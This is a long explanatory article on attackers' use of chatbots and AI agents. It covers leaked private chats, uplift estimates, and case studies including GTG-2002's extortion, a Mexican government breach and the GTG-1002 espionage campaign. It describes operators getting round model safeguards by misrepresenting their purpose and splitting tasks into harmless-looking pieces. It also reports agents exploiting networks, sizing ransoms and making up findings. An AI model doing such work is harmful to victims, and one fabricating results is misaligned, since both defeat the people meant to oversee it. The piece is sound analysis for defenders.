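# Chatbots and cyberattacks: how hackers use AI tools, how private chats are exposed, and what the evidence shows

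## What chatbots and AI agents do in a cyberattack, and why chats are a target

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter a computer system without permission, usually to steal what is in it, spy on its owner or stop it working. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, attackers have been able to get help from chatbots, which are programs built on a language model that answer a user's typed or spoken messages. More recently, they have also been able to use AI agents, which are language models connected to other software so that they can run programs and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

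Chatbots are also targets, because valuable information builds up in their stored chats. Hundreds of millions of people type private information into them, the services keep much of it, and anyone who gets into an account or a poorly protected database can read what is stored there.

In security research, a threat actor is a person or group that carries out or attempts attacks, such as a lone fraudster or a state intelligence service. Most of what they do predates AI.

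### The stages of an attack

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attackers' methods that divides an attack into 14 steps. *Hacking with AI* (2024), a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, condenses these steps into five stages and examines what a language model could add to each.

The attacker begins by choosing a target and finding out who works there, how to reach them, and what software the organisation runs. Much of this is reading and sorting public material, which language models do quickly. DFRLab expected this to mostly help attackers short of time and staff, because experienced ones already had good search and scanning tools.

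Attackers then need to get in, and one common way is phishing, which means deceiving people into giving up passwords or access. A model can write the message in fluent English or Korean and tailor it to each recipient. In two early experiments that DFRLab reviewed, both from 2023, phishing emails by experienced people drew more clicks than emails by a model. The model's advantages were that it could produce many messages and write fluently for attackers who could not.

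The other main route is an exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The evidence from early 2024 on this is now well out of date. DFRLab then cited a test in which GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time, did barely better than guessing at spotting flaws in Java code. Two years later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international panel of experts, described a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In May 2026 Google reported the first attacker it had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

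Once inside a network, an attacker looks for more passwords and wider privileges and moves from one machine to the next. This used to require someone who could understand an unfamiliar network. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes criminals who often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

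Then a spy copies the mailboxes and documents they came for, while a criminal may threaten to publish stolen files or use ransomware, which scrambles the victim's files until the victim pays. A model can write parts of such programs, though DFRLab pointed out that criminals could already buy ransomware ready-made. Models also help sort stolen material, which is perhaps a less obvious gain, since a thief may have hundreds of gigabytes of email, too much to read easily.

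Attackers try to avoid detection throughout an attack. In a 2023 demonstration, a researcher used ChatGPT to build malware that security products missed, but the researcher knew how those products worked and told the chatbot what to add. By 2026, Anthropic was describing a group whose AI agents checked whether security products had caught its malware and, if so, rebuilt it without waiting for a person.

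### From a chatbot that advises to an agent that acts

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and its business partner OpenAI released the first detailed public account of state hackers using chatbots. They had found five state-linked groups among OpenAI's users and closed their accounts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives more detail. Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence unit, asked about satellite communications and radar, both relevant to the war in Ukraine. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for experts on its own country and drafted text that it probably meant to use for phishing them. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, generated phishing emails, including one aimed at prominent feminists, and asked for help with code that would evade detection. Charcoal Typhoon, one of two Chinese groups, sought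 help with scripts and translation. The other, Salmon Typhoon, used the model much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies and notable people. When it asked for possibly malicious code, the model refused.

Microsoft concluded that the groups were treating AI as "another productivity tool". It had seen no significant attack that used the models it monitored. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reported that AI gave "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what ordinary tools already provided. The companies had pooled their information, so their statements don't independently confirm each other. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in a reassuring answer, although earlier tests with outside security experts had produced the same result.

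DFRLab published its study one day later and reached a similar view using a different method. In June 2023 it had asked four people, three of whom had never written code, to solve online hacking puzzles over a week, using ChatGPT for some levels and Google Search for others. ChatGPT was much quicker for finding a single command but did worse on problems with several parts. When participants needed to reverse a scrambled password, it produced a 30-character answer with 25 characters in the right place. The beginning and end were correct, so the error was easy to miss. One participant lost more than an hour to a false value of this kind. DFRLab concluded that models were not reliable enough to guide a novice through an entire attack or to carry one out alone, but that they did help with phishing and with gathering public information. The study included only four people and used a model that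 was already ageing, so it is weak evidence for general conclusions, and DFRLab recommended repeating the exercise with newer systems.

The faulty password illustrates the difference between a chatbot and an agent. In June 2023, ChatGPT could not run the code it wrote and could only predict what the code would print. A person had to copy the answer, try it and work out what had gone wrong. An agent runs the code itself, receives the result and tries again if there is an error.

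Agents existed in 2023, but they failed too often to be very useful. In one evaluation that DFRLab cited, an agent built on GPT-4 completed 42% of command-line tasks and 29% of web-browsing tasks. Errors add up over a long attack. Even an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time, unless it can notice its mistakes and recover from them.

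That changed in 2025. In November, Google (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive, but were deploying malware that called on AI while it ran. The same month, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which, by its account, Claude had done 80–90% of the work. The change matters mainly because it saves attackers time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that delegating to an AI system removes the human bottleneck on launching attacks, which matters most when many targets open up at once, for example after someone posts a large batch of stolen passwords.

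Assessments have struggled to keep pace with attackers' use of AI. In February 2026 Google had still not seen state groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no reports of a general-purpose AI system conducting a real attack from end to end. By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the "industrial-scale application" of generative models by attackers. In September Anthropic said that in most of the hacking operations it had chosen to publish, AI carried out or directed the work itself, while people picked the targets and reviewed the results. Neither of the two accounts from February 2024 described AI doing nearly this much.

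### What counts as uplift

An attacker's use of AI does not show that AI made much difference. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected yearly damage from a given type of attack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Suppose ten fraudsters are trying to break into small firms, and then they gain access to a capable AI model.

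| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 15 | ×1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 40 | ×2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% | ×1.2 |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $60,000 | ×1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $500,000 | $2,160,000 | ×4.3 |

None of the four quantities more than doubles, yet the damage more than quadruples.

Each row of the table shows a different form of uplift. Five people who could not have done this before have joined in. Each fraudster works faster and so reaches more firms. More attempts succeed, and some victims are larger or better defended than the fraudsters could have handled before. The table does not show that speed also leaves defenders less time to notice a theft, for example when it takes three hours instead of three days.

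The policy response depends on whether AI mostly adds unskilled attackers or strengthens skilled ones. More unskilled attackers would burden the many organisations with weak defences, which DFRLab doubted could withstand a surge of even crude attacks. If skilled attackers become stronger, the worry is espionage against governments and other well-defended targets.

So far nobody has shown that one form dominates. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated that the AI of the time raised the risk in seven. In their estimates, all four quantities contributed, and neither weak nor strong attackers gained consistently more. These are informed guesses. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, language models acting as experts supplied most of the rest, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*,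 from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that fears of autonomous AI attackers are misplaced and that the urgent problem is familiar methods becoming faster. Anthropic partly agrees, since it considers the gains across the whole course of an attack more important than the danger of new exploits. But it also claims that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", which, if right, is a bigger change than a gain in speed.

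### Where the evidence comes from

Companies that run AI models can see the attacker's requests, which victims and police usually cannot. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, try to identify who is responsible, and ban the accounts. But the company decides what to publish, and Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse". It may also have only the attacker's account of what happened to the target, as with a group that claimed it could control the charging of customers' electric cars. A provider cannot see what attackers do with an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, when they run it on their own machines.

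Forensic investigators, who start from the victim's side, can establish that a break-in took place and often what the intruder took. AI's role is harder to establish, because they can seldom tell from code who or what wrote it. Reports of this kind are therefore worded carefully. For example, a data-wiping script is described as "likely LLM-authored", and Google "believes" that AI helped with the zero-day exploit.

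Only experiments with people measure uplift directly, by giving the same tasks to participants with and without AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but the differences were not statistically significant, so chance could account for them. Refusals also complicated the results, because half of the participants with AI met at least one, and a criminal using a less restrictive model would not. Such studies take so long that attackers usually have better AI by the time the results are published.

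Testing the AI alone is cheaper, and often uses capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. The choice of test can determine the result. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a system that placed in the top 3% of a 2025 contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Scores are too high if the answers were in the model's training data, and too low if the testers fail to bring out what it can do. Most of the tests the report reviewed also measured single skills, but a real attack requires many in sequence.

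Counts of incidents have the opposite problem, because they cover real attacks but don't show why the total rises. One count in the same report shows that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, but according to the report, AI's contribution to data theft and ransomware has been limited and probably secondary to other causes. Better detection may also account for some of any such rise.

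### Why a chat history is worth stealing

People share private information with chatbots because they want help with something. A programmer might paste in a broken program that still contains a password, a manager might ask for a summary of a confidential contract, and someone else might describe symptoms or an affair because it is easier than telling a person. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, studied real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT models and found personal details in tasks where one might not expect them, such as translation and code editing.

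The largest count comes from *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to search 100,342 conversations for private data. Users of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had made these conversations public through sharing links. The model found private data in 8,131 of them, or about 8%. Names and addresses were the most common, but it also found 447 disclosures of financial details, 327 of health matters and 250 of login data such as passwords and API keys (secret codes that let a program use an online service at the key owner's expense).

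Mollaeefar and colleagues rated three quarters of the disclosures as low risk and 247 as critical. Their method agreed with expert judges only 77.5% of the time, so the smaller figures are approximate. They regard 8% as a minimum because the chats they studied were ones people were willing to share. That seems reasonable, but checking it would require reading private conversations on a large scale.

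A thief can use a working password found in a chat to get into another system immediately. Code fragments and internal server names show how a company's network is laid out, which saves the thief work in studying the next target. The thief can also use medical details and confessions for blackmail, or to write a phishing message that the victim will find hard to doubt.

In the *Chatbot Confessions* sample, conversations longer than 15,000 characters contained private data at 2.5 times the rate of short ones. In long chats, 60% of the disclosures came in the final quarter, possibly because people grow less careful as they go on. Details that reveal little on their own can also identify someone when combined. For example, a city, an employer and a rare disease may be enough, even if the user never gave a name.

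## Extortion and ransomware by criminals with little technical skill

The claim that AI now lets unskilled people carry out serious attacks usually rests on four criminal cases from 2025 and 2026. The cases differ widely in how much the attacker seems to have known beforehand and in how much outsiders have been able to check.

### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programmers, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic called this attacker GTG-2002, using the GTG label it gives to threat actors it has observed misusing its models. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

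Anthropic adopted the term "vibe hacking" for this way of working. The term comes from "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI writes it. In vibe hacking, the person sets a goal and leaves much of the method to the agent.

The attacker picked victims opportunistically. Claude Code scanned thousands of gateways that employees use to connect to office networks remotely, and listed the vulnerable ones by country and technology. Once inside a network, it identified the most important machines, collected passwords and helped the attacker gain wider access. It also disguised the attacker's programs as ordinary Microsoft tools and tried new disguises when those failed. It then extracted and sorted data, including social security numbers, bank details, patient records and defence documents under US export controls.

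The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data and used no ransomware. Claude went through each victim's finances to work out how much to demand. It wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's financial figures and number of employees and warned of trouble with industry regulators. The notes appeared when the victims' machines started up. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though a few were higher, and victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay. Claude also drew up fallback plans, such as selling the data to other criminals or blackmailing the individuals named in it. Working out a ransom from a stranger's accounts is slow, so Claude may have saved the attacker as much time here as it did on the break-ins.

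Anthropic found the operation through what it calls "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning that analysts went looking for abuse themselves. It afterwards began building a classifier, a program that sorts harmful use from harmless, for this kind of attack, so its routine checks had probably missed the activity. It also banned the accounts and gave technical details to partners.

The public account of GTG-2002 relies on Anthropic's own claims. The company named no victims, printed simulated ransom notes instead of the real ones and did not report whether anyone paid. It also described the operation as "potentially affecting" 17 organizations, so it is unclear how many of them lost data.

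The account also does not establish that the attacker was a novice. The attacker had given Claude Code a standing file of instructions that listed preferred attack methods and an order of priority for targets. Someone who can write such a file, or who knows where to get one, probably has some experience. Anthropic called the operation sophisticated and argued that one person had achieved the impact of an entire criminal team. Help of that kind increases the number of victims one attacker can reach, and it would be just as useful to an expert.

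### A ransomware seller who depended on Claude

GTG-5004, described in the same report, is a clearer example of a criminal who lacked technical skill. This person, based in Britain, had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Ransomware is difficult to write well because the encryption has to work on a stranger's computer and withstand attempts to undo it, and the program has to run before security software stops it. Anthropic concluded that without Claude, this person could not have written the encryption, the features that hide the program from analysts, or the code that manipulates the inner workings of Windows. They apparently also needed Claude to fix the program when something broke.

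The product improved as the seller kept asking for more. Early versions had basic encryption and some ability to avoid detection. Later ones deleted the copies that Windows keeps for restoring files and came with a system for controlling infected machines remotely.

The seller charged $400 for the ransomware alone, $800 for a kit that added a web console for managing victims, and $1,200 for a tool that disguises other programs so that antivirus software does not recognise them. Security researchers call this kind of business ransomware-as-a-service, because the developer supplies the software and other criminals carry out the attacks. The seller advertised the products on forums where criminals trade, but claimed they were for education and research.

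In principle, one unskilled person with a chatbot could supply ransomware to many others. But ready-made ransomware was already on sale, so Claude may only have added one more supplier. Anthropic examined the code and judged it capable, but identified no buyers and no attacks that used it, so the $400 to $1,200 figures are asking prices.

The judgement about the seller's ability is also an inference from what they asked Claude to do. People who could write a program themselves often have an AI do it to save time. The report also describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude for the code. Samples of that malware reached VirusTotal, a public website for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating them. Unlike that developer, GTG-5004 had trouble fixing the software, which is harder to explain as a way to save time.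 Anthropic banned the seller's account and introduced new ways of detecting people who upload, modify or generate malware on its service.

### The amateur who breached 14 companies

The third case is better documented because the owner of a hacked server copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine. The intruder had been using the server as a base for further attacks. The owner was a friend of the malware analysts at OALABS Research, who described the case in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026.

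It contained more than 1,000 sessions with coding agents, mostly Claude Code and occasionally OpenAI's Codex, along with tools and files from the breaches of at least 14 companies. The session records included the attacker's instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning, so they show in far more detail than Anthropic's summary of GTG-2002 what the attacker and the models each did.

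The attacker gave little technical direction, and many of his instructions were vague and needed no expertise, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Claude found which of a target's services were reachable from the internet, looked for flaws in them, wrote the exploits, checked that they gave access and collected the data. After each break-in, it produced a report like those written for penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. It also estimated the value of the stolen data in these reports. In one session, Claude ranked several victims by how much ransom they might pay.

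Codex had a smaller part. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that the attacker used it to research the market for stolen access, review reports, and check suspicious programs running on his own machines. He supplied the targets, the goals and some of the passwords himself.

He told the agents that the work was legitimate, and they seldom objected. OALABS Research counted nine policy violations recorded by Claude and one by Codex in all the logs. Most came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which a genuine tester would have little reason to ask. The count may understate how often the models declined, since VPN Central mentions several requests that Codex refused, including one to scan a live target without authorisation. The OALABS analysts also ran into multiple policy blocks when they used Claude to build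 a tool for reading the logs. The hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old when OALABS published.

The attacker's worst mistakes exposed his identity. He put the agents, with their full history, on a server that someone else owned and could inspect. He also asked Claude to help with his CV, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, when he suspected that someone had hacked one of his machines, he confirmed his home internet address while Claude was investigating. The analysts believe that he is a young man in Addis Ababa. He was also using a stolen copy of Claude Code, and its history still contained the previous owner's website projects.

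Help Net Security reports that the logs contain no confirmation that he made any money. He may have been paid later or through another channel, but Claude's dollar figures were only estimates. To make money, he would have had to find a buyer or frighten a company into paying, and an agent could not do either for him as easily as it could write an exploit.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

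An attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help break into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, discovered the operation when it recovered material from the attacker's servers. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* summarises Gambit's technical report. Claude Code produced and ran 5,317 commands from the attacker's 1,088 instructions, and it ran roughly three quarters of all the remote commands in the operation. A separate program sent data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's model, which wrote 2,597 reports on how the servers were set up.

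The attacker accessed 195 million taxpayer records at Mexico's federal tax authority and built a service for producing fake tax certificates. They also accessed 220 million civil records in Mexico City and 37 database servers in the state of Jalisco, some of which held health records and information about victims of domestic violence. Both record counts exceed Mexico's population of about 130 million, so they are not counts of the people affected. Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, classes the operation as financially motivated crime, and the fake certificates are consistent with that.

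*Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the attack affected ten agencies and a financial institution, but Gambit's later report gave nine agencies. Gambit also stood to gain from the publicity, as it had announced its public launch and $61 million in funding a week before the story broke (Security Boulevard, *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*). However, Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved.

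The best outside support comes from Dragos, an American industrial cybersecurity company. Gambit asked it to examine one victim, the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. For its report *AI in the Breach*, Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The intruder entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server connected to the systems that monitor and control the waterworks and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had not been looking for one. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the industrial systems.

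At that point Claude was clearly supplying knowledge that the attacker lacked, since Dragos saw no sign that they understood industrial equipment. But according to Hackread, the attacker began the campaign by giving Claude a 1,084-line hacking manual. Like GTG-2002's file of instructions, this suggests that the attacker knew what a competent intrusion involves, even if somebody else wrote the manual.

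### How far AI replaced skill

All four attackers used AI for work that would otherwise have taken expertise, time or both. Only the ransomware seller and the man with 14 victims seem to have been unable to commit their crimes without AI, and even in those two cases nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network-equipment maker Cisco, compared AI logs from attackers with different levels of skill. It found that what the attackers achieved depended largely on the skill they already had. Novices could produce working malicious tools, but the tools did little and the novices had trouble improving them. Skilled attackers built effective systems for breaking into networks or finding new software flaws. If this holds generally, AI helps beginners do more but does not make them as capable as experts.

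One of the novices wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic until they stopped responding. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions that would send the traffic. A model built the basic tool before it began refusing firmly. After that, he had to argue with it over every repair because he did not understand the program well enough to fix it himself.

Another log came from a man who knew the bulk-email business thoroughly but was not a programmer. He had AI build a system that sent messages to tens of millions of old addresses to see which still worked. His knowledge of email let him catch errors that a complete beginner might have accepted, such as a report that showed all 2,050 messages as delivered. The AI then spent much of its time working on faults that its earlier changes had introduced. A fault in how the system signed messages lasted through all the recorded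 sessions, and Gmail began limiting the mail.

Poor tools can still do plenty of harm, because an attacker who tries enough targets can succeed even if many attempts fail. Cisco Talos also examined a French-speaking thief's AI-built program for stealing passwords and source code. It mislabelled the flaws it was meant to exploit, and some of its features did not work as described. Even so, a single folder of stolen material held 3,048 source code files.

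Attackers also keep making mistakes that AI does not prevent. In September 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two later campaigns in Latin America. In an attack on a Mexican transport organisation, the intruders failed repeatedly to copy a password file before they found a method that worked. In the other campaign, aimed at Brazilian finance, they went through nine versions of the same tool in two hours. Unit 42 regards this trial and error as a sign of AI use, but it is weak evidence because human programmers also number their failed attempts. Unit 42 also found stronger evidence: the Mexican campaign's operators had left an AI chat interface open on their own server. The interface and other exposed files allowed researchers to study how the group worked.

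Careless attackers are bound to be overrepresented in this evidence, because OALABS, Gambit, Talos and Unit 42 all relied on material that attackers had failed to protect. An attacker who wipes their logs or runs a model on their own hardware would not appear in such material. There may be more skilled users of AI than these cases suggest.

The victims' weaknesses that researchers have described were mostly ordinary. The amateur's exploits targeted flaws that were already public. In Mexico, the attacker had scripts for 20 catalogued flaws, and Gambit's researchers believed that updating software, changing passwords and dividing networks could have stopped the intrusion. Dragos found techniques that were already well documented in public. Anthropic published too little about GTG-2002's victims to judge how well they had protected themselves. That attack did begin with a search for vulnerable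 gateways, which conventional scanning software can also find.

Scanners, which security teams have used since the 1990s to look for known flaws, would probably have found many of the same openings. But a scanner only produces a list. Someone then has to get an exploit working against each system, navigate an unfamiliar network and decide what is worth taking. The agents did much of this work. In the Monterrey case, Dragos estimated that Claude had cut the development of attack tools from days or weeks to hours. Claude also identified the link to the waterworks within hours of entering the office network.

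## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and traced it to a group it called GTG-1002. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, the company said the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. It believed the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention. Security researchers disputed the report within a day.

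The criminals in the previous cases mostly typed instructions to their agents. GTG-1002's operators instead built software that gave Claude its instructions, so one person could run attacks on several organisations at once.

### Targets, victims and attribution

The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and named no victims. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported "as many as four" and said the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic told the newspaper that the US government had not been breached, but would not say whether it had been targeted.

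Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise one of the more careful articles, began by reporting at least 30 breaches.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave more detail in testimony to Congress on 17 December. According to the official record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm. An automated check flagged the activity and people then investigated. Graham attributed the delay to the group's efforts to hide, which included spreading the work over many accounts, concealing where its traffic came from and lying to the model about the purpose of the work. Each task looked harmless by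 itself. Anthropic spent another ten days working out how large the operation was and banned accounts as it found them, so parts of the campaign may have continued during that time. It also notified affected organisations and the authorities.

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the campaign. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and Graham added that they broke for lunch.

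Office hours are weak evidence, because they fit many people in the same time zone and a careful group could imitate them. An overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it. Klein said there was further evidence he could not reveal. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that China opposes all cyberattacks and accused the United States of using the subject to smear China. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

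### What the operators decided and what Claude did

The operators' software, which Anthropic calls a framework, divided each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to separate copies of Claude. It tracked the results and used them to decide what to request next. It also connected Claude to ordinary security-testing programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking language models to other software. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that building it was the hardest part of the operation.

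Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, a person chose a target and entered it into the framework. The operators also got Claude to cooperate by misrepresenting who they were and what the work was for.

Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, working on several organisations at once and keeping a separate record for each. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the internal network and picked out the databases and other valuable machines. It did similar work against other targets, listing hundreds of services that might offer a way in.

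In the third phase, Claude looked for weaknesses, researched how to exploit them, wrote the code and tested whether it would work. It then reported its findings to a person, who reviewed them and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

Once inside, and with a person's approval, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and tried them on other machines to learn which ones each credential opened. The operators reviewed what it had collected and decided whether it could enter especially sensitive systems.

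Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, it searched databases, extracted their contents and sorted them by their value to an intelligence service. In the example for this phase, Claude also created a hidden account so the group could return later. The work in that example took Claude two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes, mostly to approve the final choice of what to steal.

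Claude kept written records throughout, which Anthropic counts as the sixth phase. A different operator could use them to take over an attack or resume it after a break. Anthropic saw signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, but did not describe what those teams did.

In a shorter summary on its website, Anthropic estimated that a person made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the person would tell Claude to continue or stop, or ask whether it was sure about a result that looked wrong.

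### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself. The company has described this figure in several ways that do not all mean the same thing.

| Where the figure appears | What Claude did 80–90% of |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's full report | "Tactical" work |
| Anthropic's web summary | The campaign |
| Graham's spoken testimony | Work that previously required humans |
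| Graham's written testimony | The campaign's tasks |

"Tactical" work is the narrowest of these, covering jobs such as scanning, testing, copying and sorting, which come after someone has chosen the target and built the tools. "The campaign" suggests the whole operation, which is hard to reconcile with Klein's remark that people did the hardest part.

The unit of the estimate is also unclear. Anthropic based it on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish a count of tasks or hours. A count of requests would give Claude a very high share, since software can send hundreds of trivial requests while a person considers one decision. Measured by time, the person's share in the two examples with timings is between 1% and 14%, depending on which ends of the ranges one uses, whereas Anthropic put human effort at 10% to 20% overall.

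Anthropic could see only what passed through its own service. If an operator tried a stolen password by hand, or spent a week repairing the framework, that work would not show up in Claude's logs. Work by the teams that later took over access would not show up there either.

The 80 to 90 percent figure includes wasted effort, such as time Claude spent on discoveries that turned out to be false. It is not a success rate, as most of the targets kept the attackers out. Anthropic also made a preliminary estimate of the labour saved. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. He gave the 80 to 90 percent figure as an example of the same effect, so the two numbers may not be independent.

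The most important omission is a comparison with ordinary automation, such as scanners and scripts. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. But in comments quoted by CyberScoop, she said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which standard tools could have done as well.

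Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes academics who disagreed about how much this matters. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible, including the small number of successful break-ins, but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial but was troubled that the AI had largely directed the sequence of steps.

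Wilkes's argument is more convincing, at least for the later phases, because ordinary scripts cannot judge which stolen records a spy agency would want. Anthropic reported that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out as text, as you would expect if it was analysing stolen files instead of explaining things to a person. Mitrokotsa's doubt is harder to answer for the scanning and password testing without the logs.

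### Invented results and a corrected figure

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data during the campaign. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported entering an internal system when it had not. Anthropic did not publish how often these errors occurred.

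The operators therefore had to check everything Claude claimed to have found, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. So much checking is hard to reconcile with the few minutes of human work in the timed examples. The checks may have been quick. Or the operators may have done them outside Claude, where Anthropic could not see them, in which case the estimate of 80 to 90 percent is too high.

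Graham listed two other limits in his testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The attacks needed a person's approval at several points to proceed, and they used only techniques that security specialists already knew.

Anthropic also corrected the attack speed given in its web summary. On 14 November, one day after publication, it changed "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The only other change it listed was an added link to the full report.

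The error was large, and it concerned one of the main arguments for Claude's autonomy. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that the tempo of the operation "proves" that the AI was working autonomously and not just assisting a person. Several requests a second is too fast for someone typing, but a simple script can send them at that rate, and so can a few dozen copies of an agent running at once. The speed shows that software was sending the requests, but not how much Claude decided for itself. The descriptions of Claude's work at each phase are better evidence of that.

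### The dispute over the report

The most common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Reports on hacking groups usually include them so that other companies can search their own records for signs of the same group.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, as CyberScoop reported. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected similar reactions. A consultant called Kostas T rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and a specialist who writes as djnn found that it did not identify which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken or who was at risk.

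The Stack contrasted the report with one that the security company Volexity had published five weeks earlier. Volexity had also concluded that a suspected Chinese group was using language models. Its report included indicators and based the conclusion on the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns. Volexity acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of AI.

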